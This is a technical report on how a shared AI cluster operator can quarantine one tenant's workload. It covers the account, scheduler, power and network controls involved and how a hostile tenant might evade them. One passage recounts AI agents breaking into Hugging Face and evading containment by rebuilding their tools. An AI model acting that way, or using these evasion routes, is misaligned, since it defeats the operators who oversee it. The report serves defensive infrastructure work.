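# Quarantining One Tenant's Workload in a Shared AI Cluster

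## What a shared AI cluster is and what quarantining a tenant means

An AI cluster is a group of servers connected by networks fast enough to let thousands of accelerators work on one job. Accelerators are the chips, mostly graphics processors (GPUs), that do the arithmetic of machine learning. Many clusters have a single customer. NVIDIA, which makes most of these chips, designs its DGX SuperPOD for one organisation with many users. In a shared cluster, the operator rents capacity to several customers, called tenants, at the same time. Quarantining a tenant means stopping its work, or cutting that work off from everything else, while the other tenants carry on. An operator might do this because intruders have taken over the tenant's account, the tenant's software is attacking someone, or a government has ordered it.

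How hard it is to quarantine a tenant depends mostly on what it shares with other tenants. Two customers on separate servers share some switches and a storage system, while two customers on halves of one chip share nearly everything.

### Who rents, and from whom

Two kinds of company sell this capacity. Hyperscalers such as AWS, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud rent out accelerators alongside their other cloud services. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, specialise in accelerators, and some have become very large. Wheatley's *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat* (2026) put CoreWeave's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $3.66 billion, up 168% in a year. Its backlog of signed but unbilled business had reached $104.2 billion by the middle of the year, according to Fortune's *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites sold out capacity* (2026).

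The biggest tenants are AI companies, some of which are cloud providers themselves. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*, a report by Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt (2026) of the research firm SemiAnalysis, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft and Amazon among the companies that rent from neoclouds. CoreWeave's results for the third quarter of 2025, published through Business Wire, include a deal with Meta worth up to about $14.2 billion. Smaller tenants include banks, telecoms companies and universities. Nanos and colleagues found traces of these, and of a national intelligence agency, on shared infrastructure while testing providers.

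Nanos and colleagues write that the frontier labs use bare metal (whole servers on which the tenant controls the operating system) and generally allow the operator no more than read-only access. So the tenants whose work might worry a government most are also the ones that keep the operator furthest from their software, and the operator has to act from outside that software. But a lab that rents an entire site has no neighbours to protect, so the operator can turn everything off.

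Some tenants resell the capacity they rent or build services on it, and their customers are sub-tenants. NVIDIA's *NCP Software Reference Guide*, a manual for cloud companies that use its hardware, treats these customers as the tenant's "end users". A typical example of such a tenant is a company that rents nodes, runs openly available models on them and sells the output by the token. Under NVIDIA's *Inference Provider Platform Requirements on GB300 NVL72 for NCPs*, the operator owns the machines and the cluster software, and the inference company owns everything that runs above them. The tenant therefore normally holds the customer list. An operator that quarantines the tenant cuts off service to all of its customers, and usually needs the tenant's help to single out one sub-tenant. The operator may still have some information about sub-tenants, since Nanos and colleagues could see the tenants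 of tenants on one provider's monitoring dashboard.

### Five ways to share a cluster

NVIDIA's *Workload Isolation* ranks bare metal first for separation among the ways of renting a node (a server), because nobody else's work runs on the machine. Bare metal also greatly reduces the access the operator may have. It costs the most, partly because the operator has to clean each server thoroughly before the next customer arrives.

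Virtual machines are cheaper. A program called a hypervisor makes one physical server behave like several separate computers, each with its own operating system, and it can give one of them a whole GPU. NVIDIA expects virtual machines to suit most needs, but it advises operators to keep each physical server to a single tenant where they can, because mixing tenants is "inherently less secure". Virtual machines have an advantage over bare metal for quarantine because the operator keeps control of a layer underneath the tenant. In the design described in NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview*, tenants never have direct access to the physical host.

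Containers, which are lighter still, package a program with the files it needs, but all the containers on a server share one kernel, the core of the operating system. Kubernetes, the standard software for managing containers, decides where each one runs. A customer may get only a namespace, a labelled compartment in a cluster that others also use. NVIDIA's documentation for Run:ai, a scheduling product, recommends namespaces, but for internal departments and trusted teams. Red Hat, which sells a version of Kubernetes, notes that because tenants share a kernel, upgrading a driver for one tenant upgrades it for all of them.

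An operator can also divide the accelerator itself. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) splits one GPU into instances with their own compute and memory, although Red Hat notes that the instances still share the driver. With time-slicing, a cruder method, tenants take turns on the chip, and the operator cannot guarantee full separation or steady performance.

In hosted inference, the customer sends prompts to a model that the provider runs and gets answers back, without renting a machine. *LLMs in Cloud* (Noor, Rafee and colleagues, 2026) describes services that handle requests from thousands of tenants at once, where the intermediate results stored for a single long session fill tens of gigabytes of accelerator memory. According to NVIDIA's *Multi-tenancy*, several accounts may share a node by default on the company's own inference platform, and the operator has to switch on anything stricter.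 Because the customer has no machine to isolate, quarantine mostly means refusing its requests.

### The layers a tenant touches

The top layer is the control plane, the operator's software that creates, schedules, connects and stops tenants' resources and handles logins and quotas. Tenants who use Kubernetes have a second control plane for their containers. NVIDIA's *Container-as-a-Service* allows the operator, an outside software company or the tenant to run this second control plane. If the tenant runs it, the operator cannot rely on it to stop a particular job and has to act on the underlying machine instead.

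The node holds ordinary processors, memory, local drives and the accelerators. It also has a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer that can switch the server on or off remotely.

NVIDIA's *Data Center Architecture* describes several networks that connect to each node. The frontend network links nodes to storage, users and the internet. It usually enters the node through a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processor, where the operator can enforce rules outside the tenant's operating system. The backend network carries traffic between accelerators in different nodes and is much faster. A separate, slow management network reaches the BMCs, and tenants should have no access to it. NVLink is NVIDIA's direct connection between GPUs. In servers with eight GPUs, it connects only the GPUs within that server. In NVIDIA's newer racks, it joins 72 GPUs across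 18 servers, so two tenants who each rent whole servers in one rack can share NVLink switches unless the operator divides them.

The cluster stores data on drives inside each node, which the operator erases between tenants, and in large systems on the frontend network, which many tenants use at once.

| Arrangement | Server | Kernel | Accelerator | Networks, network storage, operator's control plane |
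|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole bare-metal servers | Own | Own | Own | Shared |
| Virtual machines | Own or shared | Own | Usually own | Shared |
| Containers on shared servers | Shared | Shared | Own or shared | Shared |
| Fractions of an accelerator | Shared | Own in a virtual machine, otherwise shared | Shared | Shared |
| Hosted inference | Usually shared | Usually shared | Usually shared | Shared |

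The last column refers to physical equipment and central software. NVIDIA recommends that the operator divide these by configuration, giving each tenant its own virtual network, storage volumes and Kubernetes control plane. Operators do not always follow these recommendations. Nanos and colleagues say common bad designs at neoclouds include sharing a Kubernetes control plane between customers and using containers as the only barrier between them.

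### What counts as quarantine

Operators can act against a tenant in other ways that are easily mistaken for quarantine. NVIDIA's *Infrastructure-as-a-Service* treats most of them as separate capabilities. Throttling caps a tenant's use of a resource, such as storage bandwidth, to protect other tenants, but the tenant's work continues. Halting a job ends one program, but the tenant can immediately submit it again.

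Suspending an account comes closer to quarantine because it blocks logins and new requests at the control plane. But a bare-metal server that is already running doesn't need the control plane to continue, and the tenant may be able to use its own keys to log in directly. Suspension amounts to quarantine only if the operator's systems then stop or disconnect the machines.

Deleting a tenant's data goes too far for a quarantine. NVIDIA tells operators to wipe memory, restore firmware to a known state and erase local drives whenever a server passes from one customer to another. This is good practice with ordinary customers, but doing it to a suspect tenant destroys evidence and perhaps the only copy of the tenant's recent work.

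Quarantine proper means either switching a node off or disconnecting it. Switching it off ends the computation but loses whatever was in memory, including any training progress since the last save. Disconnecting it keeps the memory for investigators, but the node can go on computing for as long as it has data on its local drives.

### A running example and six criteria

Suppose a cluster has 100 nodes with 8 accelerators each. This size is realistic, since Cisco publishes a design that goes up to 128 such nodes. Tenant A rents 60 whole nodes and tenant B rents 30. The operator has divided the accelerators on the last 10 nodes, and A shares them with a third tenant, C. The operator must quarantine A.

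The nodes that A has to itself hold 480 of the 800 accelerators. If they resemble the servers in NVIDIA's *Networking Logical Architecture*, each has eight backend network adapters and one DPU, so the operator must account for 480 adapters and 60 DPUs. This is the easier part of the job, because the operator can switch off all 60 nodes without affecting any machine that B or C uses. Switching off A's other ten nodes would also shut down C.

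The result can be judged by six criteria. Completeness means that the operator has caught all of A's work: the 60 nodes, the slices on the last ten, the jobs still waiting in a queue, and anything A runs at another site or under another account name. NVIDIA requires operators that host inference companies to keep a live record of every GPU, including how it is divided and what is running on it. That record should make it simple to look up everything under A's name, but it helps less if A has a second account under another name or if the work moves. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI's research environment broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets. Nanos and colleagues recount that Hugging Face struggled to contain the agents because they kept rebuilding their tools across short-lived environments. Those agents were intruders, not paying tenants, but a list of A's workloads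 could likewise go out of date while the operator was still working through it.

Containment means that whatever still runs can reach nothing. NVIDIA's *Network Isolation* lists what a tenant can reach in normal operation: its own instances, virtual networks, local drives, backend partition and NVLink domains. How far quarantine has to shrink that list depends on its purpose. If the worry is stolen data or an attack on outsiders, cutting the frontend network may be enough. A's 60 nodes would still be connected to each other, though, and a training run across 480 accelerators might continue for quite a while. Stopping the run requires cutting A's nodes off from each other too. Read strictly, "nothing" also includes side channels and covert channels, which are unintended paths that leak information through shared hardware. This is relevant to the last ten nodes, where A and C share a great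 deal of hardware.

Non-interference means that quarantining A should not stop or slow B's and C's jobs, or let anyone gain access to their data. Harm to B or C from an action aimed at A is collateral disruption. An outage is the obvious form, but a brief disturbance on the backend network can also cause harm. The parts of a large training job wait for each other at every step, so such a disturbance could hold up all 240 of B's accelerators even though the operator never touched B's nodes.

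Speed should be measured from the order until the last piece of A's work has stopped, since one node could still be sending data out after the other 59 have stopped. A single 400-gigabit frontend port, of the kind NVIDIA specifies, could in principle move a terabyte in 20 seconds. Real internet connections are slower, but a process that takes an hour of phone calls will be too late for some purposes. Speed also conflicts with non-interference, because the quickest sure way to stop A's work on the last ten nodes is to cut their power, which would disrupt C's work.

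Reversibility matters because the order may be a mistake, or A may fix the problem and come back. The operator then needs A's data and settings intact, and machines to put them on. CoreWeave's chief executive told analysts in August 2026 that near-term capacity was "effectively sold out", Fortune reported. An operator in that position has a strong incentive to wipe the 60 idle nodes and rent them to someone else, which would in practice turn the quarantine into an eviction.

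The remaining criterion is verifiability, meaning whether an outsider, such as a regulator, can confirm the other five without taking the operator's word for them. The operator's logs and dashboards are the obvious evidence, but the operator controls them. NVIDIA describes a stronger kind of proof called remote attestation. When a server starts, a security chip records a digital fingerprint of each piece of software that loads. A checking service then sends the chip a fresh random number, so that nobody can replay an old answer, and compares the fingerprints in the reply with the expected ones. In NVIDIA's design, that service is part of the operator's own control plane. An inspector who trusted the service could learn that a node had started with approved software, but not that A's job on the node had stopped or that the operator had declared every node A was using.

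## Provider and vendor documents on stopping a tenant's machines

To stop tenant A, an operator first removes A's ability to log in and start anything new. It then ends A's running programs and cuts the power to any machine where that fails. Afterwards it keeps the machines away from other customers until somebody decides what should happen to A's data. Software manuals cover all these actions, but mostly for routine maintenance or for a customer who is leaving, so an operator has to assemble a quarantine from commands written for other purposes.

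### Blocking the account

NVIDIA's *NICo* introduces an open-source program of the same name that cloud companies use to prepare, connect and clean bare-metal servers. The operator's guide, *Tenant Management*, has a short passage on disabling a tenant, which states that NICo has no "first-class" operation for this and offers three substitutes.

The operator can remove the administrator role from all of A's users. A can then no longer manage its machines, but they keep running. NICo relies on the roles that a separate login system writes into each user's token, so an open session probably lasts until its token expires.

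The operator can also delete A's allocations, the records that entitle it to a certain number of machines. According to the passage on disabling tenants, A's existing machines then keep running, but A cannot create new ones. Elsewhere, the same guide states that NICo blocks the deletion of an allocation while running machines depend on it. The two statements conflict, but under either one, A's running machines keep running. NICo also blocks reducing an allocation below the number of machines in use, but the operator can lower it to exactly that number to prevent A from adding more.

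The last substitute is to delete the account that links A to the operator. This requires deleting the allocations first, so it completes an eviction rather than starting a quarantine.

The order of these actions matters because the guide assigns the everyday commands for rebooting and deleting a machine to the tenant's own administrator. Once the operator revokes that role, nobody at A can use those commands to shut the machines down. The operator then needs its own way to do this, and NICo provides a separate administrative tool that can reboot or release a machine directly.

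A's software may also hold signed tokens, issued by NICo, that prove its identity to other services. NVIDIA's *Delete Tenant Identity Configuration* states that after a tenant's signing keys are deleted, existing tokens keep working until the services that check them refresh their stored copies of the keys.

### Ending jobs in Kubernetes and Slurm

If the operator runs the Kubernetes cluster itself, it can act on A's programs without turning off the machines. Kubernetes groups containers into pods, and an agent on each node, the kubelet, starts and stops them.

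A quota limits what a namespace may contain, and setting it to zero pods blocks new work. According to Kubernetes' *Resource Quotas*, changing a quota does not affect anything that already exists. Project Capsule, an add-on for managing tenants, has a broader control called cordoning, which makes Kubernetes reject every request from the tenant's owner to create, change or delete anything. This helps preserve evidence because A cannot change or delete its own configuration, but A's programs keep running.

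The operator can also cordon individual nodes, which stops the scheduler from placing new pods on them. A taint is a label that repels pods, and Kubernetes' *Taints and Tolerations* describes several strengths. "NoSchedule" keeps new pods off a node, while "NoExecute" also evicts running ones. A pod's specification may contain a toleration, which exempts it from a taint, and a pod that tolerates "NoExecute" without a time limit stays on the node indefinitely. One line in the specification can match every taint. Tenants normally write these specifications, so a tenant that expects to be evicted can exempt its pods in advance unless the operator screens what it submits. A pod whose specification names a node directly also avoids "NoSchedule", because it bypasses the scheduler.

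Eviction removes pods gracefully, and draining a node evicts nearly every pod on it. According to Kubernetes' *API-initiated Eviction*, eviction respects the pod's grace period and any disruption budget, which limits how many copies of an application may be down at once. These settings protect an application during maintenance, but in a quarantine they can let tenant A slow its own removal. Once a drain succeeds, Kubernetes considers it safe to power down the machine, although the drain skips certain system pods.

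Deleting a pod is more direct. Kubernetes' *Pod Lifecycle* explains that the kubelet first has a signal sent to each container's main process, asking it to finish. After a grace period, 30 seconds by default, it has any remaining processes killed. If the kubelet restarts during the wait, the full grace period begins again. The operator can set a shorter period than the one A chose.

It can also force the deletion, but the control plane then erases its record of the pod without waiting for the node to confirm that the pod has stopped. Kubernetes' *Termination of Pods* warns that the program may continue to run "indefinitely". A's job could disappear from the operator's screen while still using accelerators, so an empty list of pods is poor evidence that a node is idle.

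Deleting a pod can also trigger a replacement, because many applications have a controller that keeps a fixed number of copies running and tries to start another as soon as a pod begins to shut down. The operator therefore has to set the quota to zero before deleting anything, so that Kubernetes rejects the replacements.

All these commands depend on contact between the control plane and the node. Pods keep running if the kubelet stops. If the connection breaks, a delete command cannot reach the node, and the pod may keep running until the connection returns. An operator that cuts a node's network before ending its jobs may therefore lose its software controls and have to turn off the node's power.

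Large training jobs often use Slurm, a scheduler from supercomputing. CoreWeave, citing SemiAnalysis, says about half of customers use it for training. Slurm's controls resemble those of Kubernetes. An administrator can set an account's job limit to zero, which blocks new jobs but leaves running ones alone. When a job is cancelled, Slurm signals its processes to exit and kills any that remain after a wait, which is 30 seconds by default, as in Kubernetes. Slurm can also suspend a job, which freezes its processes but keeps them in memory so that the job can resume later. However, a frozen program still occupies the accelerator's memory, and the accelerator finishes any work it has already received.

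Some vendors do not intend their multi-tenancy features for hostile tenants. HPE's *Multi-Tenancy Support*, which covers the company's supercomputers, limits multi-tenancy to tenants that resemble business units of one company and have no malicious intent. An operator that uses such a feature to contain a hostile customer is relying on protection the vendor does not promise.

### Virtual machines

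With virtual machines, the operator also has the hypervisor, which controls when each machine gets processor time and which parts of the server's memory it can use. The hypervisor does this without relying on the tenant's operating system.

Accelerators complicate this because a GPU can read and write a server's memory without going through the processor. Without a safeguard, a tenant in control of a GPU could program it to copy a neighbour's data. Red Hat describes how the hypervisor prevents this with an IOMMU, a hardware unit that limits which memory a device can reach. When the operator assigns a GPU to a virtual machine, the hypervisor gives the IOMMU a map of that machine's memory. The IOMMU checks every address the GPU requests against the map and blocks access to anything outside it, including the host's own memory. It does not control traffic that passes directly between GPUs over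 NVLink, so the operator has to divide NVLink separately.

The hypervisor can pause a virtual machine by giving it no more processor time. The machine's memory stays intact, so investigators can copy it, and the operator can later resume the machine where it left off. This is close to ideal for a quarantine, except that the GPU, again, may keep processing work that the machine queued before the pause. The operator can also stop the machine. An ordinary stop asks the tenant's operating system to shut down, while a forced stop ends the machine immediately. Both erase the contents of memory but preserve virtual disks on permanent storage.

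Providers that rent out bare metal give up the hypervisor. CoreWeave replaces part of it with Nimbus, its own software, which runs on the DPU, a network card in each server. The company says Nimbus performs a hypervisor's typical security role. Nimbus can help confine a tenant by separating its network and encrypting its data, but it cannot pause the tenant because the DPU doesn't allocate time on the server's processor.

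### Confidential computing

Some tenants want to hide their work from the operator as well as from other tenants. With confidential computing, the processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor cannot obtain. AMD sells this feature as SEV-SNP and Intel as TDX. NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs since the H100 generation can work with such a virtual machine and also prevent the host from reading GPU memory. An operator that copies the protected memory gets only encrypted data.

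A tenant cannot use confidential computing to resist a quarantine. The hypervisor still decides when a protected virtual machine gets processor time, and it can stop giving it any. The baseboard management controller (BMC) still controls the server's power. AMD and Intel both exclude denial of service by the host from the attacks that their confidential computing features are meant to prevent.

It does make a quarantine less informative, because the operator cannot read memory to find out what A was computing and cannot save a usable copy for investigators without A's help. A government could still have the work stopped, but to learn what the work was, it would have to rely on other evidence, such as network records and power use.

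### Bare metal and the power switch

On a bare-metal server, the operator's surest control is the BMC. NVIDIA's *Redfish Commands for Compute Tray* lists the commands for the servers in one of the company's 72-GPU racks. Redfish is a standard way of sending commands to a BMC over the management network. One command requests a graceful shutdown, but a tenant that controls the server's operating system can configure it to ignore the request. Another, "ForceOff", cuts the power without waiting for the operating system. A separate setting keeps the server off when power returns after an outage, so that A's nodes don't restart by accident.

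NICo can send these commands itself, and NVIDIA's *Redfish Workflow* lists "ForceOff" as a supported operation. But the everyday commands in the guide to managing tenants offer only a reboot, which interrupts A's work for a few minutes and then normally restarts A's operating system.

The power switch works as a control only if the tenant cannot reach it. NVIDIA's *Redfish APIs Support* explains how to set up an internal network link between a server's operating system and its BMC. This link is convenient for a company that owns the server, but on a rented server it could let a tenant with the right password control the power settings. According to NVIDIA's *Day 0, Day 1, and Day 2 Lifecycle*, NICo closes this link before handing the server over and also locks the basic firmware settings.

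The DPU runs its own operating system, and NVIDIA provides a separate command to shut it down, so a complete record of a stopped node should give the state of both the host and the DPU.

These hardware controls matter most with frontier labs, which use bare metal and, as Nanos and colleagues report, generally give the operator read-only access. NVIDIA designed NICo for such tenants. NVIDIA's *Overview* lists NICo's principles, which include treating the machine as untrustworthy and imposing no requirements on its operating system. According to NVIDIA's *Scope and Boundaries*, NICo's role ends once the server begins booting the tenant's chosen operating system, and others manage everything above that point.

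When a lab runs its own Kubernetes or Slurm, the operator has none of the scheduler's controls. The operator may be able to see which nodes are busy, but it cannot single out one training run, cut off one sub-tenant or make the lab's software save its progress before a shutdown. It can still disable the lab's account, disconnect whole nodes from outside and switch them off.

| Action | Effect on new work | Effect on running work | Possible when a tenant runs its own software on bare metal? |
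|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke logins and roles | Blocks requests to the operator's control plane | None | Yes |
| Set a quota or job limit to zero | Blocks it | None | No |
| Cordon a node or add a "NoSchedule" taint | Blocks most of it on that node | None | No |
| Add a "NoExecute" taint | Blocks most of it on that node | Ends it, unless the pod has an exemption | No |
| Delete a pod or cancel a job | None | Ends it after a grace period | No |
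| Suspend a Slurm job | None | Freezes processes, but the GPU finishes queued work | No |
| Pause a virtual machine | Blocks it in that machine | Freezes processors, but the GPU may finish queued work | No |
| Force the power off through the BMC | Blocks it on that node | Ends it at once and loses the contents of memory | Yes |

An operator with read-only access to a lab's software may still be able to cut power to the lab's machines. In NVIDIA's design, the tenant has no access to any baseboard management controller (BMC), the chip used to switch a server on or off remotely. But a contract could still require the operator to notify the lab, or get its agreement, before cutting power. A technical manual is therefore not enough to determine whether the operator would be free to act on a government's order within minutes.

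### Applying the sequence to tenant A

Suppose A runs its own software on its 60 whole nodes and uses its share of the last ten nodes to run pods in a Kubernetes cluster that the operator controls. The operator first lists everything under A's name. It then revokes A's roles, lowers A's allocation to the 60 machines already in use and sets A's Kubernetes quota to zero. A can no longer expand, but all its work is still running.

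The operator next deletes A's pods on the ten shared nodes with a short grace period, and checks on each node that the processes have ended. It should not put a "NoExecute" taint on a whole node, because that would evict tenant C's pods too. Recent versions of Kubernetes let an administrator taint a single device instead. This helps if A and C have separate devices, but the taint applies to every pod that shares the device. If A's program keeps running and the operator cannot free the accelerator another way, the operator must either leave the program running or cut C's power.

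For the 60 whole nodes, the operator sends "ForceOff" to each BMC, sets each server to stay off and reads back its power state. A script can send the 60 commands at nearly the same time. All 480 accelerators then stop, while B's 30 nodes keep their power. If one BMC fails to respond, a technician may have to disconnect that server by hand.

The manuals are good evidence that the necessary controls exist and that their designers intended them to work without the tenant's consent. They cannot show whether a particular operator has set up the controls properly, whether its staff hold working passwords for all 60 BMCs, or whether A has found a way to interfere. In one minor example, the statements about allocations conflict, so only a test would show what the software does. The manuals also give no figure for how long it takes to stop a tenant of this size. CoreWeave's account has the added weakness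 of appearing in marketing material. An operator could answer most of these questions by rehearsing the procedure on its own machines and recording the result.

### Holding and cleaning the nodes

After switching the nodes off, the operator should avoid deleting the instances. In NICo, deleting a bare-metal instance starts a cleaning process that erases its drives and then returns the server to the pool for other customers. NVIDIA warns that terminated instances cannot be recovered.

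NICo "quarantines" servers whose firmware it cannot bring up to standard, and a health alert can block a server from being rented out. These features are for faulty equipment, and the guide to managing tenants doesn't describe a hold for a suspect customer's machines. The operator can improvise one by keeping A's instances in NICo's records while the servers are off, which prevents NICo from assigning the servers to anyone else.

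NVIDIA's *Tenant Lifecycle Cleanup* describes how to clean the machines if A is not coming back. NICo restarts the server into the operator's own small operating system and moves the DPU off A's networks. It securely erases the local drives, checks a setting that controls memory wiping and resets the InfiniBand adapters. It then checks the firmware and takes an inventory before marking the server as ready. If it fails to erase one of the fast local drives, the server stays out of the pool.

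NVIDIA's guide to managing tenants says that GPU and system memory will be wiped, but the cleaning instructions only check that a firmware setting has the value 1. That setting tells the server to overwrite its memory when it restarts, so passing the check doesn't prove that the overwrite happened. An operator that wants more certainty can disconnect the server from mains power until its memory has lost its contents, but NVIDIA leaves this manual step to each site's policy.

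Firmware is harder to clean because it survives the erasure of a drive. NICo compares the firmware versions on the server and its DPU with the site's approved versions. A skilled intruder could alter firmware and keep the version number, so a match is weak evidence that the firmware is clean. Attestation, which compares fingerprints of the software that loads, is stronger. According to NVIDIA, attestation is off by default, operators who turn it on can run it in a permissive mode, and site policy determines what effect the measurements have. Operators can also choose to reinstall all the firmware manually.

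The DPU leaves the most serious gap. Nanos and colleagues note that it stores its firmware and operating system on the card, so reinstalling the server's own operating system does not undo changes to the DPU. In the default mode of NVIDIA's BlueField cards, an administrator of the server can install a complete new system on the DPU, and on bare metal that administrator is usually the tenant. Tenant A could therefore have altered the device that is supposed to confine it, and the changes could survive both the quarantine and the cleaning. Nanos and colleagues advise operators to run the cards in a mode that blocks access from the server, and to reinstall the DPU's software and firmware between customers. They also found that some neoclouds, lacking an automated way to rebuild servers, pass them from one tenant to the next without rebuilding them.

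## Vendor documents on cutting a tenant's network connections

An operator can disconnect A's machines instead of switching them off if it wants to preserve their memory or only needs to stop A from attacking outsiders. This takes several changes. NVIDIA's overview of network isolation describes Ethernet, InfiniBand and NVLink as independent systems, each with its own controls and checks. The frontend network runs on Ethernet, while the backend uses InfiniBand or a second Ethernet network.

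### How the frontend network separates tenants

Tenants on a frontend network share cables and switches, but each has its own virtual private cloud (VPC), a private network defined in software. Operators often build VPCs with VXLAN, which wraps each packet in another packet labelled with the VPC's number. The switches along the route read only the outer packet, so they can carry every tenant's traffic.

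NVIDIA's *VPC Network Virtualization* explains that NICo controls which machines can reach each other by keeping a separate routing table for each VPC on the DPU of each server involved. When one of A's nodes starts, its DPU announces the node's address with a tag based on A's VPC number. Other DPUs copy the address only into tables that accept the tag. B's tables don't, so B's nodes have no route to A's.

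Two sets of filters add to this separation. According to NVIDIA's *Network Security Groups*, the DPU first applies a site-wide list of forbidden addresses. This list typically covers the management network, and no tenant can override it. The DPU then applies security groups, which are lists of rules that permit or deny traffic by address, protocol and port. Tenants write their own security groups, but the operator can add rules that take effect before any tenant's.

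Those operator rules are an awkward way to block A because they apply to the whole site, and the operator would have to limit each one to A's addresses. Changing them also requires restarting part of NICo. An emergency tool lets the operator edit A's own security group instead. However, a group attached to one machine replaces the group attached to its VPC, so a block on the VPC does not affect any machine that has its own group. NICo's general "configuration synced" flag does not cover security groups, and NICo reports their rollout separately.

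A new rule may also fail to cut connections that are already open. In Oracle's cloud, according to the company's *Network Security Groups*, a packet can pass if it belongs to an existing connection that the system is tracking. An upload that began before the order might therefore continue. Removing the machine's route avoids this problem.

### The setting that isolates a node

NVIDIA's *Networking Integrations* identifies "use_admin_network" as the setting that cuts a tenant's network connections. When it is on, the DPU moves the server's network interfaces from the tenant's routing table to one reserved for the operator, so the server can no longer exchange traffic with any tenant's machines. NICo keeps the tenant's requested configuration, which should make the change easy to reverse. Each DPU fetches its configuration from NICo every 30 seconds, so A's 60 DPUs should all receive the change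 within about half a minute. NVIDIA gives no figure for how long they take to apply it.

NICo turns this setting on when a server has no tenant, when the tenant has no interfaces configured on that DPU, or during provisioning, repair and termination. These conditions do not include suspicion of a running tenant. Terminating A's machines would turn the setting on but also destroy the evidence.

The operator may be able to avoid this by removing all of A's interfaces through a live update, which doesn't restart the server. It would need to test whether NICo accepts an update that leaves a machine with no interfaces, and it should also test what A's machines can reach afterwards. Machines on the operator's network can normally communicate with each other, as in any other VPC. In the termination procedure, each server is running the operator's own software by the time it joins that network. If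 sixty machines joined while still under A's control, they might be able to contact each other or attack the services that set up new servers.

NICo also has a quarantine state for machines under investigation, which restricts a machine's traffic without removing it from its VPC. This is the closest NICo feature to what the operator needs. But NVIDIA describes it as internal behaviour that is triggered by a machine's lifecycle and health alerts and that operators cannot configure. NVIDIA also does not list the traffic it blocks.

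NVIDIA's *Flat VPCs and Zero-DPU Hosts* makes the network operator responsible for routing and filtering for servers that have no DPU under NICo's control. NICo might therefore list A's machines under a private network that nobody has set up on the switches.

The operator also shouldn't treat a record marked "deleted" as strong evidence that a machine is offline. An earlier version of NVIDIA's overview said that NICo would not report a machine as deleted until every network had removed it. The current version says that NICo waits for the DPUs, but that this is not confirmation from every network. Force deletion, an option for machines stuck in an error state, doesn't wait for the DPUs by default. NVIDIA's *Force Deleting and Rebuilding Hosts* warns that this option can leave the tenant's operating system running.

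### Why a DPU can resist a tenant with root access

A tenant with root access, meaning full control of a server's operating system, can delete any firewall that runs on that system. The DPU enforces its rules outside that system, in a virtual switch that carries all traffic between the server and the frontend network. Root access to the server does not by itself give A a login on the DPU, so A can't delete the operator's rules there.

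This protection depends on the DPU's mode. NVIDIA's *Modes of Operation* classifies the default mode of BlueField DPUs as "host-trusted". Unless the operator locks the option, a tenant with root access can switch the card to a mode in which it acts as an ordinary network adapter. On the BlueField-3, this turns off the card's processors, so the card would stop enforcing the operator's rules once it resets.

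In zero-trust mode, the server cannot change the card's mode, and the operator manages the card through the card's own processor or BMC. The operator can also set individual restrictions that stop the server from taking ownership of the network port, reading hardware counters, tracing the card's activity, using a direct channel into the card or replacing its firmware. NVIDIA's sample command for turning on zero-trust mode includes all of these restrictions except the one on firmware, so an inspector should check each one.

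### How InfiniBand separates tenants

In most current designs the DPU protects only the frontend, and the separation works differently on the backend.

An InfiniBand network has a central controller called the subnet manager. It discovers devices, assigns their addresses, sets routes and determines which devices may communicate. NVIDIA's version is part of its Unified Fabric Manager (UFM) product.

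The subnet manager places each tenant's ports in a partition. NVIDIA's *Security in InfiniBand* explains that nearly every packet carries a 16-bit partition key, or P_Key. Fifteen bits give the partition's number, and the remaining bit shows whether the port is a full or a limited member. Two ports can communicate only if their partition numbers match and at least one is a full member. If tenant A's ports are full members of partition 5 and tenant B's are full members of partition 6, A's nodes can reach each other but not B's. The adapter checks the key, and so does the neighbouring switch if the operator has turned on enforcement there. A program on the server can use only the partitions the subnet manager has assigned to its port.

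Every device also belongs to a default partition, which the subnet manager uses to contact it. The tenants' ports should be limited members of this partition so that they can reach the manager but not each other. However, NVIDIA's *Practical Guidelines* states that UFM makes nodes full members unless the operator changes the setting. If the setting is unchanged, A's nodes could still communicate with each other and with B's after the operator removed them from A's own partition.

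### Keys that protect the partitions

P_Keys do not apply to the packets that subnet managers use to configure devices. A tenant that could send such packets might change the partitions, so InfiniBand has other keys to prevent this. A device with a management key (M_Key) rejects configuration commands that lack it. A subnet manager key (SM_Key) stops an impostor from taking over as manager, and an SA_Key protects sensitive requests to the manager's database. The operator can also turn on a firewall in each adapter to block configuration packets from the server.

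NVIDIA's announcement of new InfiniBand security profiles calls tenants "cryptographically and logically separated", but the company's security reference describes InfiniBand keys as access tokens that play no part in cryptographic operations. The keys control who can communicate but do not encrypt a tenant's data.

The two companies' accounts also differ on whether a tenant can fake an adapter's identity. The subnet manager identifies each adapter by a 64-bit number called a GUID. NVIDIA has written that fixed GUIDs make spoofing "nearly impossible", but Oracle, a cloud provider that rents out InfiniBand clusters, found that a tenant with root access can change them. NVIDIA also acknowledges the risk from untrusted adapters in its security reference. If A copied the GUID of one of B's adapters, the subnet manager might disable both adapters, letting A disrupt B's work during a quarantine.

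Oracle records every GUID at the factory and gives the subnet manager a complete map of which device belongs on which switch port. An adapter with a copied GUID then appears on the wrong port, and the manager disables only that port. Oracle also gives each device its own management key, changes the keys daily and allows only signed firmware on the adapters. It describes laboratory validation of its controls but publishes no results, so its account is better evidence of careful design than of how well the controls work.

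NVIDIA says InfiniBand's security features "remain underutilized" because InfiniBand is less widely understood than Ethernet. Its new profiles let an operator turn on a set of them at once. The "Bare Metal Cloud" profile separates tenants with P_Keys, and "Secured Bare Metal Cloud" adds the other keys, checks on GUIDs and limits on how fast nodes can send management requests. A regulator would need to know which profile or equivalent settings a site uses, because "InfiniBand isolation" could mean either.

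### Removing tenant A from the backend

To isolate A on InfiniBand, the operator removes the 480 ports on A's whole nodes from A's partition. According to NVIDIA's *InfiniBand Partitioning*, NICo compares the actual membership of each partition with its own records every 60 seconds by default. It adds missing ports and removes any that should not be there. It checks again about a second after making a change.

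If the operator removes A's ports directly in UFM and leaves NICo's records unchanged, NICo will detect the difference and put the ports back, which could undo the quarantine. NVIDIA provides an emergency command for removing a server's ports, but NICo might reverse that too. It is safer to save a copy of A's InfiniBand settings, clear them in NICo's records and let NICo remove the ports. The operator can then check the result in UFM.

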